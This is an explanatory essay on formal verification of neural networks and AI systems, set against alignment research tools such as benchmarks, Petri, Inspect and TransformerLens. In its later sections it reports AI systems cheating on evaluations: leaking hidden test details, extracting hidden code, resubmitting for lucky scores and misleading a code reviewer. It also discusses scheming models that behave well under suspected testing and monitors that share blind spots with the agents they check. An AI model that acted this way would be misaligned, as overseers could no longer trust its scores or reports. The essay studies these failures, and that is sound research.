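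Existing methods work for the ordinary software in an AI system. The seL4 proof holds for any user program, including one that runs a language model. If the model has no capability to a part of memory, it cannot change that part. But the theorem does not restrict how the model uses the access it has, so a model with permission to send email can send harmful email.

### Bounding a network's output

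Most theorems about networks concern local robustness, the property that small changes to an input do not change the answer. An image classifier computes a score f_j(x) for each class j and picks the class with the highest score. If it puts the image x in class c, it is locally robust at x when

$$\forall x'.\quad \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \implies f_c(x') > f_j(x')\ \text{ for every } j \neq c.$$

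Each x_i is one brightness value, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A common choice for ε is 1/255, the smallest possible change in an ordinary digital image.

Here is a network with two inputs and two neurons:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2),\qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2),\qquad y = h_1 - h_2.$$

Suppose a positive y means class A, the input is (1, 0.5), and ε is 0.1. Interval arithmetic replaces every number with a lower and an upper bound:

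$$\begin{aligned}
x_1 &\in [0.9,\ 1.1], & x_2 &\in [0.4,\ 0.6],\\
h_1 &\in [1.3,\ 1.7], & h_2 &\in [0.3,\ 0.7],\\
y &\in [1.3 - 0.7,\ 1.7 - 0.3] = [0.6,\ 1.4].
\end{aligned}$$

The output is always positive, so the network is robust at this input. The true range of y is 0.8 to 1.2. The calculated range is wider because it combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, which no single input produces.

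With ε = 0.3, the same method gives y ∈ [−0.2, 2.1], which is too wide to prove the property, although y never falls below 0.4. Splitting the inputs into two cases completes the proof. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.4. If x₁ < x₂, then h₂ is 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.9.

The best current tools both track how each neuron depends on the inputs and split any case where the bounds are too loose. The number of cases can double with every neuron, so a network with 300 neurons could have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases, and the tools have to choose their splits carefully.

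### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers have compared such tools every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools and 3,373 problems in the main track. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the tool has to prove the property or find a counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties and refuted 1,182, which together make up 94% of the problems. Its results on five of the benchmarks show how much the difficulty varies:

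| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG-16 was the largest network, at about a fiftieth the size of the 7-billion-parameter language model that researchers trained on seL4 proofs. Size is a poor guide to difficulty. Some VGG-16 problems allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters, but they use attention, the mechanism behind language models, which is harder to bound. The people who proposed this benchmark had already cut the transformers down to two or three layers, and these networks classify only about 60%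 of images correctly. They also removed the images that a simple method could verify, so the results understate what the tools can do.

Researchers can train a network to be easier to verify, but training it to be robust to larger changes makes it less accurate. One network in the competition classifies 83.5% of a set of small images correctly, and α,β-CROWN can prove it correct and robust on 66.0% of them for ε = 2/255. For a network of the same design trained for ε = 8/255, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%.

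These tools are not LCF-style. The organisers penalised 955 answers from Agate, an early prototype, 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. The organisers usually detect a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while no other tool proved more than 123, and the organisers gave it full marks. Its answers may be right, but the benchmark would rarely expose a faulty tool, because its designers had removed most images for which they could find a counterexample.

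A checkable proof would settle such doubts. For the two-neuron network, it would consist of the case split and two short inequalities, which Isabelle's kernel could easily check. Ladner and colleagues mention growing research on producing such proofs and say that a longer-term goal of the competition is to require them. Such proofs are needed more now that AI may have written the tools. Vibecheck, whose developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that AI wrote the code at their request, came second without a penalty in the main track.

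Even a correct proof may concern a slightly different network from the one people run, because many verification methods assume exact real numbers, while computers round the result of each operation. Rounding can change the network's answer for inputs near the boundary between two classes.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

Local robustness concerns one input at a time, and proving it does not require understanding how the network works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) proves lower bounds on a network's accuracy over all its inputs, and uses an explanation of how the network works to shorten the proof. The networks are small transformers whose only layer is an attention layer, and their task is to return the largest of K numbers.

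Suppose K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63. The obvious proof is to run the network on all 64⁴ lists (about 16.8 million) and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but each additional number in the list makes the proof 64 times longer.

A shorter proof needs an explanation of what the network does. An attention layer gives every number in the list a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. It then adds up the numbers' weighted contributions to the score of each possible answer. The explanation might be that the network gives most of the weight to the largest number, m, and copies it.

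In a simplified version of the argument, suppose that for some group of lists m has a weight of at least 1 − η. Suppose also that m's own contribution favours the answer m over any other by at least g, and that the other numbers favour a wrong answer by at most h. Then the right answer leads by at least

$$(1-\eta)\,g - \eta\,h.$$

With g = 10, h = 20 and η = 0.1, the lead is at least 7, so the network is right on all these lists. If the largest numbers in a list are close together, η might be 0.4, and the formula gives −2. The proof then has to count those lists as errors, although the network may answer them correctly. In this simplified setting, the calculation needs only tables of 4,096 entries, one for each pair of numbers, so the proof is much shorter, but it guarantees a lower accuracy.

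Gross and colleagues tried proofs based on different amounts of understanding and found preliminary evidence that more understanding allows shorter proofs. They also found that the tightness of the bound can measure how faithful the explanation is. The main obstacle was that an explanation never matches the parameters exactly, and the remainder looks like noise. A proof must assume that the noise does as much damage as possible at every step, so the losses add up even if they would rarely all occur together. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing some worst-case guarantees with typical-case estimates, but the result would no longer be a proof in the usual sense.

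*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) reports that Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) have since worked with the same method, and presents it as a general test for explanations. A program takes the network's parameters and a proposed explanation and returns a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy. A better explanation should yield a higher bound from a shorter calculation. The networks in the 2024 experiments were very different from current AI systems, because they had one layer and a task people can define exactly.

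The talk *Provably Safe AI*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes extracting a program from a network instead. An automated procedure examined a network that had learned to add and produced Python code for the same task. The researchers then used Dafny, the language behind Ironclad, to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly. The speaker calls this a toy example. The proof is about the Python code, so it applies to the network only if someone also proves that the two agree. People could run the code in place of the network, but only for tasks simple enough that a program can be extracted.

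### Systems that replace themselves

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) uses HOL4 to study a system that may install a new version of itself once someone has proved the new version safe. The example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file. Benja Fallenstein was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the safety of advanced AI, and Ramana Kumar is one of CakeML's developers.

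If every new version keeps the same replacement mechanism, people need to verify the system's proof checker only once. If the mechanism may change, each version has to rely on a reflection principle, which has the form "if φ is provable, then φ is true". A consistent logic strong enough for Gödel's second incompleteness theorem to apply cannot prove this principle for itself, because taking φ to be False would give a proof of its own consistency, which the theorem rules out.

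Fallenstein and Kumar get around this with an extra assumption about very large infinite sets, known as strongly inaccessible cardinals. Inside HOL, such a set provides a model in which every theorem of ordinary HOL is true. Write L(t) for the assumption that t such sets exist, each larger than the one before. Write Safe(t, v) for "version v, and any versions it permits, behave safely for t updates". The system installs v only if it receives a proof of

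$$\forall t.\quad L(t) \implies \mathrm{Safe}(t, v).$$

Fallenstein and Kumar's theorem is that if this statement is provable, then

$$\forall t.\quad L(t+1) \implies \mathrm{Safe}(t, v).$$

The conclusion needs one more large set than the proof did. Now let v₀ be the first version, and suppose people have verified everything about it except its replacement mechanism. Any version v that it installs has passed the test, so under L(t + 1) v is safe for t updates. This makes v₀ safe for t + 1 updates, counting the one that installed v. The result,

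$$L(t+1) \implies \mathrm{Safe}(t+1, v_0),$$

has the same form as the statement that the system demands of a new version. Later versions can therefore use the same argument about their own successors. Someone who wants the guarantee for any number of updates has to accept L(t) for every t, which follows from a stronger axiom that set theorists already study.

The automation took about 1,800 lines of ML and 1,000 lines of proof script. MIRI reported in *New paper* (2015) that building it exposed problems the theory had not, mostly because definitions in HOL can apply to many types at once. The next step was to model simple agents in HOL.

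The theorem holds for almost any definition of Safe, but does not include one. In Fallenstein and Kumar's simplest concrete example, Safe(t, v) just means v ≠ t + 1.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

To prove something about an AI system's effect on the world, people need a formal description of the world. David Dalrymple and colleagues made this the basis of a general proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A guaranteed safe AI system has three parts besides the AI itself. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system satisfies the specification in the world model. The verifier may produce a proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. If W is a set of possible world models, such a bound has the form

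$$\text{for every } w \in W:\quad P_w(\text{the system violates the specification}) \le \delta.$$

VNN-COMP contains a small example of this pattern. A network controls a simulated four-rotor drone moving in two dimensions. The world model is a second small network that approximates how the drone moves. The specification requires an energy-like quantity to fall as the drone moves, so that the drone settles down. α,β-CROWN solved all 80 of these problems, proving 68 and finding counterexamples to 12. If the second network does not match how a real drone behaves in wind, the real drone may crash despite a proof.

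ARIA, a British government research agency, supports a much larger effort, Safeguarded AI, with £59 million. Dalrymple launched the programme in 2024. It was meant to demonstrate AI with mathematical safety guarantees in areas such as energy grids, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifiable "gatekeeper".

That plan has changed. ARIA was about to select a team to train specialised AI models for the programme, but cancelled the selection. In a November 2025 interview with ARIA (2025), the director explained that ordinary AI progress would soon provide many of the same capabilities. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports that the £18 million set aside for this training went to verification tools instead. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

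ARIA has also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, but first-round projects will run to their scheduled end. Its *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new cybersecurity projects that share £22 million, on subjects from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. A further call for proposals has a cut-off date of 31 October 2026, according to the programme's funding page, and the programme ends in late 2027. For now, most of the new money goes to proofs about software and hardware, where seL4 and CompCert have already shown that such proofs are possible. Ammann still hopes to move on to physical systems as the tools improve.

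### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson doubts that formal methods can provide strong guarantees about AI in the real world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules, and that even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about starting conditions, which is very hard to obtain. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, makes a similar point about proposals that would require a model of human biology. The speaker compares requiring such a model to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and says that the function of about 40% of human RNA is unknown.

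Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model need not be complete. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where people use the system. The model can also be deliberately pessimistic. For example, someone verifying a drone can allow for any wind up to a certain speed instead of predicting the wind.

This answer works well for drones and power grids but less well for a general-purpose assistant, which affects the world mostly through what people do after reading its responses. A pessimistic model that allowed for every possible human reaction could not rule out harm, just as the interval calculation with ε = 0.3 could not rule out a negative output. A narrower model would require a reliable theory of how people react.

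Ammann also proposes checking during operation whether observations still fit the model, with a simpler backup controller ready to take over if they don't. This helps if the mismatch shows up early enough to act on, but not if someone has already followed harmful advice.

Supporters of formal methods also argue that past experience is a poor guide, because AI will make proofs much easier to produce and more capable attackers will make them more necessary. The xv6 proof supports the claim that proofs will become easier. But Dickson's objection is about missing knowledge rather than the difficulty of producing proofs. AI might help scientists build better models of biology, but people would still have to test those models against the world.

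Another dispute is about competition. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* welcomes the use of AI to write verified software, but thinks such software would be too uncompetitive to replace generally capable AI. The speaker in *Provably Safe AI* would change the competition by law, and compares AI without quantitative safety bounds to drugs without them, which companies may not sell. This would require governments to act, and ARIA has already scaled back its hopes for international agreement.

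### The missing specification

Suppose people had an excellent world model. They would still have to define what they want the AI system to do or avoid. Ammann suggests, as one form of specification, a limit on how much more likely the system makes a harmful outcome than doing nothing would:

$$P(H \mid \text{the system acts}) - P(H \mid \text{nobody acts}) \le \delta.$$

The difficult part is defining H, the set of harmful outcomes. For a power grid, H could be "some line carries more than its maximum load", which engineers can express in numbers. For an assistant that answers questions on any subject, H would have to cover deception, bad medical advice and help with crimes, among other things, and nobody knows how to write this as a formula. A system that never does anything satisfies the limit, just as a compiler that rejects every program satisfies CompCert's theorem, so people would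 need a second specification for usefulness.

Local robustness avoids this problem by taking the right answer from a labelled example. Nobody has a formal definition of a stop sign, so the property only requires the network to give the same answer for all similar images. A network can therefore be robust while confidently mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

For VNN-COMP, researchers have tried to specify properties of sentence classifiers. One classifier is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, so that a chatbot can answer honestly. The researchers took examples of such questions and generated variants with the same meaning, partly with a language model. They turned each variant into a point in a 30-dimensional space and drew the smallest box around the variants of each question. The property to be proved is that the classifier gives the right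 answer everywhere in the box.

α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems in this benchmark, which also covers questions about medical safety. The properties held in 418 cases and failed in 662. But a box probably contains many points that correspond to no sentence, so some counterexamples may not matter. It may also leave out a way of asking the question that nobody generated, and then the proof does not cover it. The verification is complete, and it is still unclear how well a box captures "every way of asking this question".

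seL4's designers could decide what each system call should do and write it down. They might make mistakes, but nobody else had a better claim to know what the microkernel was for. An AI system that affects many people has no such authority behind its specification. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs. Part of ARIA's programme therefore studies how groups with different preferences could agree on acceptable risks, and how people can find errors in the resulting formulas.

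## Does alignment research lack comparable tools?

Alignment researchers share a lot of software. Some of it lets them study a model's internal calculations, and some of it runs tests on a model and scores the results. To decide whether these tools are comparable to Isabelle or Coq, it helps to separate five functions that a proof assistant performs:

| Function | How a proof assistant performs it |
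|---|---|
| Independent checking | the kernel applies the same rules to every proof, whoever or whatever wrote it |
| Shared language | every claim is a formula with a fixed meaning in the assistant's logic |
| Accumulation | a theorem from one project can serve as a premise in another |
| Safe automation | tactics and hammers can search however they like, because the kernel checks the result |
| Upkeep | after a change, rechecking shows which proofs no longer work |

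### Independent checking

In June 2026 the nonprofit METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task it packed code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depends on how one counts such attempts:

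| Cheating attempts count as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| nothing (left out of the data) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, so the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work. Neither of the other methods is obviously right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly, and counting it as a success credits the model with solving a problem it avoided.

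METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

The model's misbehaviour was partly reassuring, because it showed that OpenAI could detect it. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model might have learned to hide its misbehaviour. A good result on such a test can therefore mean either that the model is safer or that it is better at deceiving the testers.

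#### Two faulty benchmarks

Tests can also be wrong when nobody cheats. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from the history of open-source software. The model receives a description of a fault and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws.

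In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details missing from the description. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so it rejected any correct solution that used a different name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

These flaws affect about 82 of the 500 problems. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%, and the leading score was already 80.9%. Models had also seen some of the answers. The problems come from public code that many companies use for training, and every model OpenAI examined could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description for some of the problems.

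OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents under human supervision flagged 200 tasks, and engineers flagged 249 in a separate review. Some tests check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass.

The highest pass rate on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If the engineers are right, only 482 tasks are sound, so the model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. It may have guessed what the tests required, remembered the answer, or passed with an incomplete solution.

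#### Language models as judges

Researchers can't write a simple test for behaviour such as deception, so they often use another language model to judge it, as in Anthropic's tool Petri. An auditor model creates a scenario, converses with the tested model over several turns, and simulates any tools that model may use (Meridian Labs, *Inspect Petri*). A judge model then scores the transcript using a fixed list of criteria. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

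A model can influence a test's result if it recognises the test. Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program warn that a scheming model could behave well whenever it suspects an evaluation, which would make auditors underestimate the risk. They gave the auditor instructions, tool definitions and code from real deployments. In audits for reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how people score its work, this raised a measure of realism from 4.6% to 32.8% but did not significantly change how often the models hacked. For the same reason, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built a more realistic environment on top of Petri that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company.

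The judge can also be wrong. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) note in *Judge Reliability Harness* that language models can agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. But the same model may change its score when someone rewords the instructions, or favour long answers and answers like its own. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) call language-model judges the dominant way to evaluate language models. A judge is reliable if it gives a transcript the same score every time, but that score may still not be a valid measure of deception.

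#### What a proof kernel does differently

Kernels have bugs too, and AI systems have found ways to exploit them. But when someone finds a proof of False, everyone agrees that the kernel is wrong, and its developers can fix it. By contrast, the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol come from the same runs, and someone has to decide which one to use. Coq's kernel requires no such decision because it only checks whether a proof term has the right type.

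Evaluations and proofs also serve different purposes. SWE-bench measures the ability of the model that wrote the solution, so it matters where the solution came from. A solution that a model remembers may repair the fault perfectly, but it is little evidence that the model could repair a new fault. A proof, however, establishes its theorem equally well whether an agent found it or copied it from a library.

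Better software can't remove this difference. Much of alignment research is about what a model can do or is inclined to do, and checking that will always depend partly on how the model behaves during the test.

### Shared language and accumulation

UK AISI's *Inspect* is a framework that gives researchers common building blocks for evaluations, such as tools for the model to use and methods for scoring its answers. According to *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, more than 240 people have contributed to its code, and a companion collection has over 200 ready-made evaluations. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, gave up its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, and METR built its evaluation platform on Inspect.

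Inspect standardises how people run a test and record the results, but not what the results mean. One benchmark might count only false statements as deception, while another might also count misleading true statements. An Isabelle user would have to prove that the two definitions match, but nothing forces people to do this for two deception benchmarks.

Safety cases come closer to proofs. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write them for railways and nuclear plants, and some AI developers have taken up the idea. Part of one might look like this:

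```
Claim:     the model cannot carry out task T without help
Evidence:  it solved few of the problems in benchmark B
Premise:   any model that can carry out T can solve most of B
```

If the tests in B reject many correct solutions, the premise is false and the low score doesn't support the claim. A reader has to notice this, because no program checks whether the evidence and the premise establish the claim. OpenAI acknowledges that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases. If such an argument were written in Isabelle, the kernel could check the logic, but the premise would be an unproved axiom.

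Interpretability researchers, who study how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour, have a precise shared language for part of their work. The TransformerLens library lets them read, change or delete the numbers at any named point in a model while it runs. The name `blocks.0.hook_in` refers to the input of the first block of layers in every model that follows this naming scheme. Two researchers can therefore agree exactly on where they looked, but they have no equally precise way to state what they found, such as that some part of the model represents deception.

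Neuronpedia's *Introduction* describes a public database of such findings. It covers 8.6 million neurons in 10 models, with explanations that researchers have contributed, and more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models. Visitors can test many of the explanations with their own text. A library lemma about lists applies to every program that uses the same lists, but an explanation of a neuron is a hypothesis about one model, and the neuron with the same number in another model may do something unrelated.

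Alignment research thus accumulates software and methods more easily than conclusions. Publishing a proof makes it easier for others to build on, but benchmarks can lose value as people use them, because models can learn any answers that are published.

### Automation and its checks

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do alignment research. The study, from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, covered ten failures, including deception, obedience to harmful requests, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small open model so that it failed less often.

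1. An agent reads earlier results, chooses a method and describes it in a short paper. It cannot change the paper after seeing the result.
2. A monitor checks that the code uses no benchmark data and does not copy the behaviour of a stronger model. Another monitor compares the code with the paper.
3. The code trains the small model for about 30 minutes.
4. A separate program tests the trained model on three to five benchmarks. The agent receives the scores but never sees the test questions.
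5. The agents share their results and try again, for up to 48 hours.

If the untrained model scores s₀ on a benchmark and the trained one scores s, the method has closed this fraction of the gap to a perfect score of 1:

$$c = \frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}.$$

The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, its ordinary average is 60%, but its geometric mean is

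$$\sqrt[3]{0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0} = 0.$$

An agent therefore can't succeed by improving scores on only the easiest benchmarks. The evaluator also rejects any method that makes the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. On a benchmark that Chen and colleagues had hidden from the agents, the top method improved the model for all ten failures. The final test was Petri, which nobody had used to choose a method in these experiments. The retrained models did better on it than the originals for almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

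For comparison, 28 experienced researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea in each case. But the agents had an advantage, because they tried about 150 methods for a typical failure and could learn from each result, while the researchers could not revise their ideas. The highest of 150 noisy scores is also likely to be partly due to luck.

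Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by luck. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden step. Some attempts combined these tricks. One repeated submission reached the top three for its failure, but none of the 39 became a reported method.

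The design resembles Sledgehammer, where outside provers search for a proof and Isabelle checks it. But resubmitting a false proof to Isabelle gains nothing, whereas repeated submissions to a noisy benchmark can produce a better score by chance. The monitors and the agents both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so they may share blind spots, just as lean4lean shared a bug with Lean's kernel. The 39 attempts are only those the monitors caught, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

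In a smaller experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 created about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on them closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. This is weaker evidence than the main experiments because the agent improved its training data using Petri, which also produced the reported scores.

### Upkeep

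TransformerLens originally reimplemented every kind of model it supported. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, explains that this let people write an analysis once and run it on many models. But supporting a new kind of model took a lot of work, and any difference from a model's original code could introduce a bug, so the library fell behind the field. Version 3, released in April 2026, instead adds a common interface to the original code. It supports 48 kinds of model, about twice as many as version 2 at its release, and tests compare its outputs with those of the original models.

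The new version also changed some numbers that older analyses relied on. A language model gives each possible next word a score z_i and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same constant c to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{z_i + c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + c}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Older versions of TransformerLens shifted the scores so that their average was zero. Scores of 5, 3 and 1 became 2, 0 and −2. According to the migration guide, version 3 keeps the original scores unless the user turns on a compatibility mode. An analysis that reads the scores directly may therefore give a different answer without raising an error. By contrast, an Isabelle proof that relied on the old numbers would usually fail, and someone would have to repair it.

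Funding for this kind of work has been small. Bryce Meyer, then the main developer, asked donors on the crowdfunding site Manifund for $10,000 to cover two months of work on the new version. One commenter said that more than 500 public code repositories depended on the library. Meyer later found enough money to work full-time until the end of the year, then stepped back, and Larson took over in February 2026. Other tools have institutional support. UK AISI maintains Inspect, and Anthropic handed Petri to the nonprofit Meridian Labs in May 2026.

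### Should tools come first?

Some people conclude from such problems that shared tools deserve more investment. In a note for TransformerLens, Neel Nanda says he wrote it after leaving Anthropic because the open tools for studying a model's internals had frustrated him. UK AISI says that every team attempting serious evaluation has to build much of the supporting infrastructure from scratch. Each team would benefit if somebody else did this work, so too little of it may get done.

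The history of verification suggests a stronger argument, that tools should come before other alignment research. Better proof assistants made a proof like seL4's practical to attempt, and better alignment tools might do the same for projects that currently look impractical. AI agents make this more urgent, because when five agents produce 150 methods in two days, people can't examine each one closely, and the results are only as trustworthy as the automatic checks.

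The main objection is that tools cannot mature until researchers know what to check. Logicians had known for decades what a valid proof was when Milner designed his kernel, but alignment researchers have no specification of good behaviour for a general-purpose assistant. Chen and colleagues similarly note that their agents have nothing to improve if a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark.

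Building tools too early can also commit people to the wrong design. TransformerLens was designed to represent every model with one implementation, which took more work as new kinds of model appeared. Interpretability methods keep changing too. Neuronpedia's newer tools include natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's internal numbers into English, whereas earlier methods produced lists of numbered features. A standard format for findings chosen a few years ago might not suit these newer methods.

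People who favour investing in tools can reply that the seL4 team also started before its theory was complete. It developed its memory model and refinement rules during the project. Alignment research has made some progress in the same way. Petri's users encountered models that recognised its tests, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced measures against this. Users of SWE-bench learned how hard it is to write a test that accepts every correct program and rejects every wrong one.

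This is a good reply to the claim that theory has to be finished first. But the seL4 team knew from the start that it wanted to prove functional correctness, and it could always use Isabelle to check whether it had proved the theorems it stated. Alignment researchers often have to work out the goal and the way to check it at the same time.

The case for investing early is therefore strongest for tools that do not depend on a definition of alignment. Secure environments for running untrusted agents, complete logs, hidden test data and reliable access to a model's internals will be useful whatever researchers decide to check. Before building a tool that certifies a model as aligned, however, developers would have to say what the certificate means.
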